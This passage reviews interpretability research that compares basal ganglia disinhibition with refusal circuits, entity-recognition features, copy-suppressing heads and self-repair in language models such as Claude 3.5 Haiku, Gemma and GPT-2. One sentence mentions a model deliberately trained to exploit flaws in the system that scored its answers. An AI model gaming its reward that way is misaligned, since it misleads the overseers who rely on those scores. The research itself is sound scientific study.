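A head that rests on a sink until something relevant appears is off by default, and Ran-Milo calls this its "default state". Whether turning the head on counts as disinhibition is harder to settle, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. In the earlier example, lowering the sink's score from 5 to −4 would remove the block, while leaving it at 5 and raising the other three scores from 0 to 9 would overpower it. Removing a block and overpowering it are different mechanisms in the brain, but within one softmax these two changes give exactly the same weights and so have the same effect on everything downstream.

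A clearer difference is that tonic inhibition from the basal ganglia suppresses other parts of the brain, whereas a resting attention head writes almost nothing to the residual stream and so holds back only its own output. The closest counterpart to a resting head in the basal ganglia is probably a striatal neuron in its inactive down-state.

Ablation should have different effects in the two kinds of rest. Silencing a rat's basal ganglia output nuclei releases behaviour that they had been blocking. Removing an attention head while it attends to an empty sink should change almost nothing, because the head was contributing almost nothing. If a transformer has a counterpart to tonic inhibition, removing it should make a suppressed output appear.

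## Refusals that are on by default and switched off by recognition

The closest known match to tonic inhibition in a language model is a circuit that makes the model decline questions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

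Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for Haiku's MLPs out of 30 million features, many of which respond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a map of how features excite or inhibit each other to produce the next token. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself.

Language models first learn to continue text, which encourages guessing. Haiku continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and wrote that it could not find a sports figure with that name. Later training had discouraged guessing in the role of the Assistant, the character that replies to users.

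In the attribution graph for the chat, features that respond to almost any exchange between a human and the Assistant excite a group of "can't answer" features, which push Haiku toward "I apologize". The "can't answer" features therefore seem to be on by default in every chat. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names excite "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Features related to sport push toward the name of a sport, but Lindsey and colleagues describe this pathway as "outvoted".

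They then asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan excited features for known entities and known answers, which inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were weaker than in the Batkin chat or inactive, and Haiku replied "Basketball". The Jordan features and the word "sport" promoted that answer by separate routes, with "sport" promoting sports in general.

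The Jordan features therefore support an answer and help remove the refusal that competes with it. This double effect resembles the branching connections of command systems in the basal ganglia model, although Lindsey and colleagues do not compare it with the brain.

### Raising and lowering the features

In the Batkin chat, when the researchers artificially raised the known-entity and known-answer features, Haiku stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. It guessed because nothing supplied a correct answer. In the Jordan chat, lowering the known-answer features sometimes made Haiku reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

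The same circuit may explain a mistake Haiku makes without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it had no reliable information. When they asked about Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan chat were active for Karpathy too, though more weakly. Strongly inhibiting them made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually made Haiku refuse. Recognizing the name had apparently switched off the refusal, even though Haiku could not name a real paper.

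Other results fit the circuit less well. Raising the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The known-answer features may have kept inhibiting the "can't answer" features directly, or the "unknown name" features may matter less than the graph implies. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the circuit is an example of what can happen in Haiku rather than a general account of its refusals.

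### Familiar and unfamiliar entities in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found related features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on basketball players, films, songs and cities, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded mostly to known entities of all four kinds, such as Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded mostly to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

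These features were found in the base model, before chat training, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. With the unknown-entity feature's direction added to its residual stream, the smaller chat model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly.

They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is the closest experiment in Gemma to silencing the basal ganglia's output nuclei, because removing a suppressing signal allowed the model to answer. Since the model didn't know the entities, most of those answers were presumably invented.

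Chat training seems to have connected refusal to a recognition system that the base model already had. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Batkin test on a Gemma base model and found that it did not refuse by default. The model's top guess was "golf", with a probability of 12.1%. The post then boosted 4,697 features in the Batkin prompt, all of them active for Jordan but not for Batkin. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top guess.

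In Haiku, raising the general known-answer features had produced a random sport, whereas Jordan's own features produced Jordan's sport. This suggests that whether the model answers is partly separate from what it answers. But the post does not isolate a circuit, because removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt did about as much damage as removing the same number at random.

### Large pushes and ordinary values

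Ferrando and colleagues added pushes about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself. A push of that size could change the output through routes the model does not normally use. To check this, Che and Li (2026, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*) re-examined the same two features in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model.

They confirmed that a large push raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Next, they changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value the large push had reached raised them by 12 points.

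Che and Li also paired questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped feature values within each pair. The model declined the unknown-entity questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Giving each known-entity question its partner's value for the unknown-entity feature reproduced only 12% of that difference, and the opposite swap removed 7%. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero. In contrast, a set of grammar features in another model accounted for about 95% of the corresponding effect in both directions.

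A single feature might miss a signal that the model spreads over many features, so the researchers repeated the swaps with the average difference between known and unknown entities. The comparison with disinhibition depends most on the swap that makes an unknown entity look known, because this is how recognition would remove a refusal. In Gemma, this swap eliminated 61% of the difference in refusals. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it eliminated only 7%, although the reverse swap reproduced 89% of the difference. Llama may therefore have backup routes that maintain refusals when one signal disappears.

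*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports stronger control in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka asked the model in Polish about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and steered it along a single direction that separated familiar from unfamiliar names. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" cut refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them.

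Calculated from the published formula, these pushes were about 39% and 13% of the length of the residual-stream vector, far smaller than those in Gemma 2. Random pushes of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the text incoherent. However, Brzezinka pushed at every token while the model was writing. Brzezinka acknowledges that the experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model's own recognition of a name normally controls them this way.

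### Detecting an invented entity without refusing

A model can also internally distinguish invented things from real ones and still fail to refuse questions about the invented ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two groups using the model's activations. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

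The average difference between the groups' activations also gave a direction that separated them perfectly. Pushing the model along this direction made it refuse less often. One feature responded to 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 did not change refusals. A different detection direction, built from typical opening words such as "Unfortunately", cut made-up answers to about 40%.

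Galeone and colleagues explain the failure with geometry. The direction for detecting invented entities is almost at right angles to the one for producing refusals, with a cosine of 0.12 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared, but part of this consistency probably comes from their method. They built both directions from lists of opening words, and the lists share "I", "The" and "It". If all the word vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, the shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

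The angle also doesn't predict what a model will do. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every invented question. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that Llama's refusals use a pathway that their directions don't capture.

To connect detection to refusal in Gemma, one experiment rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. In a new test, pushing along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. The rotation may have contributed little, because in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

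Some other models have a recognition signal but never refused in testing. Brzezinka could separate real from invented Polish names in all four model families in the study. But when Brzezinka tested the largest model from each family for refusals, three of them, including two adapted for Polish, gave 1,600 answers each without refusing. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, refused 52% to 64% of the time about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time about cities. It seems to have learned to refuse biographical questions in particular, rather than questions about unfamiliar things in general.

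A larger model's recognition signal isn't necessarily useful. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. Che and Li report that steering this one feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate, and that ablating several features increased hallucination.

Comparison with the basal ganglia makes these failures less surprising. A rat's cortex can represent a predator without the rat fleeing, because the signal must reach the right basal ganglia channel strongly enough to open it. Likewise, in a transformer, detection affects a refusal only if training has connected the two.

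### Refusing or attempting by default

Models also differ in their default response. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. Every refusal was to a question about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model almost never refused just because a fact was obscure. Kazei also searched 32,768 features and found several that marked refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. This suggests that Qwen tries to answer by default and refuses when a cue, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal, unlike Haiku, which refuses by default.

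Kazei groups Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku and thinks that training after the initial text prediction determines the default. That is plausible, since Haiku also guesses when it has no chat format. The evidence for the grouping is weaker. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, but a model with no default refusal could reach that figure if unfamiliar material triggered its refusals. Gemma 2 declined only a third of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, so if it refuses by default, that default is usually overridden.

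Kazei's experiments also distinguish starting a refusal from completing one. Raising a single feature in Qwen changed the first token to a refusal opening, usually "As", for all 30 wrong answers tested. Only about a third of the replies were full refusals, because the model often went on to answer. Forcing the reply to begin with those words had the same effect. When Kazei pushed in the opposite direction, 77% of refusals became wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. In Qwen, then, the refusal direction controls how a reply opens and leaves the model's knowledge mostly unchanged.

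### How closely the circuit matches disinhibition

Haiku's circuit fits the basal ganglia model well on the two points specific to that model. The circuit opposes answering before the question gives it a reason to, and recognition switches this opposition off instead of overpowering it. The opposition depends on the chat format, whereas output neurons in the basal ganglia model fire without any input, but this difference hardly matters in a chat, where the format is always present.

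A feature can be on by default without being inhibitory. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Features for this goal were active in every chat, but they promoted behaviour instead of holding it back. Haiku's "can't answer" features also promote a behaviour, in this case an apology. A language model can't stay silent, so the closest it can come to doing nothing is to decline to answer.

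The apology and the answer therefore compete through additions to their logits. Suppose the sport features add 3 to the logit of "tennis", and the "can't answer" features add 5 to the logit of "I", the first word of "I apologize". The apology is ahead by 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as "tennis". If recognition reduces the addition to "I" from 5 to 1, "tennis" is ahead by 2 and the odds reverse. The sport features add 3 to "tennis" in both cases. In the basal ganglia model, the losing action's command would be blocked before it reached the muscles. Haiku differs from that model because its refusal features make the apology more likely than the answer without blocking the features that promote the answer.

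Some blocking may happen earlier in the process. Ferrando and colleagues found that certain attention heads in Gemma, which carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known, which could leave the model with too little information to answer. An attribution graph could not reveal such an effect in Haiku, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

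The evidence that recognition switches off refusals at ordinary activation strengths is weak. Che and Li asked about the same things by common and rare names, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole residual-stream vector for the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none.

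The refusal features are at least partly shared. The same known-answer features were active for a question about sport and one about research papers, and Ferrando and colleagues' features covered four kinds of entity. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals of harmful requests, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts and six models. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, and their differences became more prominent in later layers. A shared refusal mechanism still differs from a central selector, which would compare the possible answers with one another.

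In Haiku, recognition affects whether the model answers, while other features determine what the answer is. In the Batkin chat, raising the known-answer features removed the refusal but did not favour any sport. In the 2001 model, by contrast, releasing an action also determines which one the animal performs. Haiku's circuit is more like a single gate in front of all the answers. It may have more in common with the urgency signal recorded in monkeys, which makes an animal more ready to commit without specifying which target to choose.

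## Attention heads that suppress a likely answer

The refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku oppose every answer at once. Other parts of language models lower the score of one particular token when the model is already likely to produce it. The best-understood example is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by current standards, so the findings may not carry over to newer models.

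### How one head lowers a repeated word

Words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again, so copying an earlier word is often a good guess. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed how L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), corrects this mistake. The head attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so the model predicts "war" instead. Without the head, the model predicts "love".

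Copy suppression has three steps: earlier layers predict a token, an attention head finds that token earlier in the text, and the head lowers the token's logit. Suppose "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" has 4. If the head subtracts 2 from "love", "war" is ahead by 1, although the head has added nothing to "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the last two steps in the head's weights. The query–key weights determine where a head attends, and the output–value weights determine what it writes. To test the output–value weights, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, the head also lowered the logits of words closely related to the one it attended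 to. After attending to "prisons", for example, it lowered "prison" most.

To test the query–key part, they gave the head a query that represented a predicted token and calculated which token it would attend to most. The head attended most to that same token in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token the model had read rather than one it was predicting, so the head responds to predictions and not just to repetition. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 Small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so a head that merely matched identical tokens might also pass the first test.

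To find out how much of the head's effect these steps explain, the researchers removed everything else it does. At each position in ordinary web text, they kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that, they kept only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, and compared this with the shift when they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average:

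effect explained = 1 − (shift with the reduced head / shift with the averaged head)

The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect, which is high for a test on ordinary text, but the figure depends on the measure. It was only 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's error on each token.

The researchers also know less about what activates the head than about what it writes. In a stricter test, they calculated the head's attention using only the directions in the residual stream that represent predicted tokens. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after some adjustments. The head must also use other information that accompanies a prediction, which they could not identify.

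### The heads that opposed the right name

Researchers found the attention head L10H7 before anyone could explain it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" 99.3% of the time. The model produces the name mainly through three heads called name movers, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

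Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attended to the same name and lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they keep the model's predictions from being too confident, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

Copy suppression explains why these heads oppose the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer. The negative heads have no special role in identifying indirect objects. The published version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adds that heads with this effect on names also tend to lower the score of the correct continuation when a sequence of random tokens repeats. The two behaviours looked unrelated until researchers studied the heads on ordinary text.

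The name task also involves four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Other heads first detect that "John" has appeared twice. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the name movers' queries and makes them attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads therefore lower John's logit only indirectly. The information they carry includes both the repeated name and the position of its first appearance, and the position matters more.

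Suppose a name mover's match scores for "Mary" and "John" are both 2. Softmax splits the head's attention equally, so the head copies both names. If the S-inhibition heads reduce the score for "John" to −1, "Mary" gets 95% of the attention. The name mover then copies very little of "John", and no later component has to cancel it.

S-inhibition is therefore closer to a selector than copy suppression is, because it keeps most of the losing name out of the final sum. But it depends on only one of the names being repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the one about John's gift, so that both names appeared twice, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences.

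### Why a model would lower a likely answer

Training rewards accurate probabilities, not just correct top predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the copied one is right 90% of the time. A model that gives the copied token a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.47 nats. Lowering that probability to 90% reduces the average loss to 0.33 nats, even though the top prediction stays the same.

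L10H7 seems to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make its predictions more confident, but L10H7 and L11H10 make them less confident. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7's direct effect was large enough to shift the whole model between overconfidence and underconfidence. The head increases the model's error on almost as many tokens as it decreases it, but it reduces error on average. This pattern is expected from a head that lowers confidence, since doing so slightly increases the error whenever the confident guess was right.

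Better calibration could be a side effect, however, and McDougall and colleagues offer two other explanations for why such heads form. The heads may correct naive copying by earlier layers, or they may counteract the built-in tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same vectors for input and output. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate vectors and also have copy-suppressing heads, though weaker ones. To test the copying explanation, the researchers suggested checking whether suppression appears during training at about the same time as copying.

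Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since followed both processes in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models temporarily did worse than chance on the name task. At its lowest point, the smallest model preferred the right name only 31.7% of the time. A group of heads was already copying the repeated, wrong name, but the head that would later suppress this name gave it less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that share was 85% and the model had begun to recover.

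The researchers then put the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the early model. In the smallest model, this raised the average logit advantage of the right name from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap between the early and the fully trained model. In the two larger models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

The order supports the copying explanation, since a suppressor is useful only once there is something to suppress. Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that the training data could also produce this order. The heads they describe make the wrong name less likely, which helps with the task, whereas L10H7 makes the right name less likely.

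A suppressing head doesn't always react to a copying head. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which one head suppresses the tokens that another copies. The suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output, so it can't be detecting and correcting that head's mistakes. The two heads compete additively, pushing in opposite directions, and their sum is better calibrated than the copying head alone.

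### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had found every head that copies the right name. The logit difference between the names fell by only 5%, because later heads changed their output and made up for most of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, although it can happen without any mechanism that detects damage.

Copy suppression causes some self-repair automatically. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head responds by subtracting 2, for a net gain of 1. If the name movers are ablated, the suppressing head no longer subtracts anything. The ablation lowers the logit by only 1, even though the name movers were contributing 3.

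McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's contribution before and after ablating the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the compensation. Backup heads also contributed, but by a different mechanism. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, then attend to it more and copy it themselves once the name movers are ablated.

The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. After L10H7 lowers a token, the model predicts that token less strongly, so L11H10 lowers it less. If researchers ablate L10H7, L11H10 suppresses more.

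Self-repair also happens outside the name task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families running on ordinary text. Later components often compensated, but rarely completely, and the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

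Part of the compensation came from the rescaling step before the logits. The model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and amplifies everything that remains. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, then without any other compensation

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

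Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the average, and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of this. If the divisor falls so that S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. This figure can't be added to the 39% for copy suppression, which is a share of the compensation in one task rather than of the lost effect.

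They also found neurons in the last MLP that partly erase what earlier heads write. When a head stops writing, these neurons erase less, which partly makes up for the loss. A few neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the single most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. Different neurons were involved for different text, so no single set of neurons seems to do this for all text.

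Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that many layers reduce whatever error remains in the answer represented so far in the residual stream. If one head fails to reduce an error, a later head can still do so. As evidence, they added a head's output to its own input, and some heads then wrote less, as if the error had already been reduced. But other heads wrote more, and some basic kinds of head did not seem to undergo self-repair.

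Self-repair makes ablation a less reliable guide to what a component does. A component can contribute a lot and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it, because other components compensate. Some of this compensation may be an artefact of the ablation itself, which can put a model into a state that no real text would produce.

### Suppression in larger models

Single heads as clear-cut as L10H7 seem harder to find in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller effect. They suggest that models with more heads divide the suppression among them. On the name task, these models had no clear division between heads that made the right name more likely and heads that made it less likely.

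*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares the predictions of Gemma 3 models on prompts with and without a negation that changes the answer. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the researchers reset five heads to the outputs they had produced without the negation. This shifted the balance between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

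For one of the five heads, the researchers reset only what it read from the answer tokens. The original answer became more likely and the alternative slightly less so, so the head normally helps suppress the original answer. The experiment shows that heads in a fairly recent model suppress an answer when the prompt requires it, but not that they respond to a prediction the way L10H7 does.

MLP neurons can suppress tokens too. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) distinguishes prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, from suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, but near the end the balance shifts suddenly toward suppression neurons. The same order appeared in models trained from different random starting weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output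 Functionality* (2025) reports that both kinds also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a larger open model.

Suppression at the very end of a model leaves little room for the repeated exchanges that mutual inhibition needs. Looped models might leave more, because they run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds suppression neurons in the repeated block of one looped model, Ouro, but in the others these neurons tend to sit in a final section that runs only once. So training does not usually seem to put suppression neurons where they could support several rounds of mutual suppression, even when the design allows it.

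Lindsey and colleagues often found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a particular token and lower that token's logit, a puzzling form of late suppression. When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", some features raise the logit of "Austin" while another lowers it. "Austin" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so this can't be copy suppression in the strict sense.

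Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence, but they don't know exactly what the features do, why they are so common or why they stand out only in late layers. Confidence may not be the whole explanation. One feature that lowers "rabbit" also raises "ra" and "bit", which are pieces of the same word, so part of its effect could be on how the model splits the word into tokens rather than on how strongly it favours the word.

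Models can also become less confident without singling out a token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, which lengthen the residual stream vector so that the rescaling step shrinks the differences between all the logits. If two tokens have logits of 3 and 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If both logits are halved, the first is still about 2.7 times as likely. The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which can move the predictions closer to how often each token occurs in general text.

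Entropy neurons scale the support for every option together, as the urgency signal does in monkeys, but they make the model less committed instead of more. The attention head L10H7 can change which token ranks highest because it acts on one token at a time.

### Feedback instead of a gate

The answers below cover the five questions from the basal ganglia model for each kind of head. They are inferences from the experiments, since none of these studies made the comparison.

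| Question | Copy-suppressing head L10H7 | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| Block at rest? | No, it responds to a prediction | No, they respond to a repeated name |
| Winner released by lifting it? | No | No |
| Shared parts receive all bids? | Partly: it can act on most tokens, but only if they are already in the text | Not shown beyond the name task |
| One scale? | Yes, attention scores and logits | Yes, attention scores |
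| Losers cut off? | No, and it may lower the winner | Mostly, by redirecting attention |

The third answer is closer than it may seem. L10H7 works on most of the vocabulary, and its softmax does something like comparing bids: earlier tokens compete for attention, and the most strongly predicted ones tend to get the most. But the head then lowers the logit of the token that wins, whereas the basal ganglia release the action with the strongest bid.

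In the 2001 model, a stronger bid for an action reduces the inhibition of that action, whereas L10H7 suppresses a token more when the prediction of that token is stronger. L10H7 therefore provides negative feedback. Self-repair shows the same relationship in reverse, because suppression weakens when the prediction does.

The basal ganglia model also contains negative feedback, though outside the part that releases actions. The feedback loop behind capacity scaling limits total excitation as more actions compete, and L10H7 similarly keeps copying from making the model too confident. However, the loop in the brain runs continuously, while L10H7 acts once for each token the model predicts. After L10H7 acts, only one layer of heads and two MLPs can respond to its output before the model computes the logits.

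## How pushes to answer and to abstain add up across layers

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, treat a language model's choice between trying to answer a question and declining as an additive competition among all of the model's attention heads and MLPs. They wanted to explain why models often answer questions that have no answer, even when their activations contain information that something is missing.

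### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that tend to open a reply that declines to answer, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". They counted every other token as the start of an answer. The margin is then

Δ = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A Δ of zero or more means the model leans toward answering, and a negative Δ means it leans toward abstaining. The researchers measured Δ at the end of the question, before the model produced any text. Its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

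Suppose someone asks who will win the World Cup in 2050. The model gives "Brazil" a logit of 7, "The" 5, "I" 6 and "Unfortunately" 4. The margin is 7 − 6 = 1, so "Brazil" is about 2.7 times as likely as "I". (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is a sum too:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here κ collects the token embedding and any biases, and each *v* is the contribution of one component. To get *v*, the researchers take the dot product of the component's output with the difference between the output vectors of the two leading tokens ("Brazil" minus "I"). A positive *v* pushes toward answering and a negative one toward abstaining. The World Cup margin might break down like this:

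| Source | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and biases | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Early MLP | +3.0 | 3.5 |
| Early head | +1.5 | 5.0 |
| Late head | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Late MLP | −2.5 | 1.0 |

If the late MLP contributed −4 instead of −2.5, the total would be −0.5 and the model would abstain, even though every push toward answering would be just as strong.

### How often the sum comes out wrong

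Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In one, the unanswerable questions have no known answer. In another, they are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In the third, they require several steps of reasoning, and one of the necessary documents is missing.

When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. The models still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

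Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on these false answers, but false abstentions were just as common. Averaging their published figures shows that the models preferred to abstain on 29% of the answerable questions. The models therefore weren't simply too eager to answer; the sum separated the two kinds of question imperfectly, with errors in both directions.

### Finding the components that matter

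To find the components behind the decision, the researchers adapted the method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied each candidate component's output by a gate between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they trained the gates twice more, once with constant pressure to open them and once with constant pressure to close them.

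Nearly half of the gates followed the pressure, so their components made little difference. The researchers classed a component as answer-promoting (in their terms, commitment-promoting) if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. Together, these components form the commit–abstain circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLPs. Its contributions alone gave the margin the correct sign for 88.4% of test questions.

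The researchers gated only 72 to 87 shortlisted candidates in each model, which limited the size of these circuits. The limit probably had little effect, because no circuit gained more than three components when they quadrupled the shortlist for three models.

The names of the two groups are more misleading. The method classifies a component by whether it contributes more on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by which way it pushes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward answering in both cases, but the method classes it as abstention-promoting. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as answer-promoting, although it pushes toward abstaining only on unanswerable questions, as a useful correction should. Nam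 and colleagues call heads whose gates stay closed "interfering", which describes them better.

### Removing and amplifying the two groups

Surprisingly, removing the answer-promoting components mostly made models answer more. Across the ten models, they switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of test questions and the other way on only 3.4%. This makes sense if the group includes components that push toward abstaining when a question has no answer. Removing the group also made the margin much worse at separating questions that have an answer from those that don't, and in Qwen 3.5 4B the separation fell below chance.

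Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of questions to answering and 7.8% to abstaining. Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for the whole imbalance. In the other eight, the switches averaged 9.2% to answering and 9.5% to abstaining, so removal did not cause the net shift toward answering that losing a brake would.

Amplifying the groups produced effects closer to what their names suggest. Tripling the output of the answer-promoting components cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised false answers from 29.6% to 41.8%. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% and raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. At this strength, the two groups seem to have effects of about the same size.

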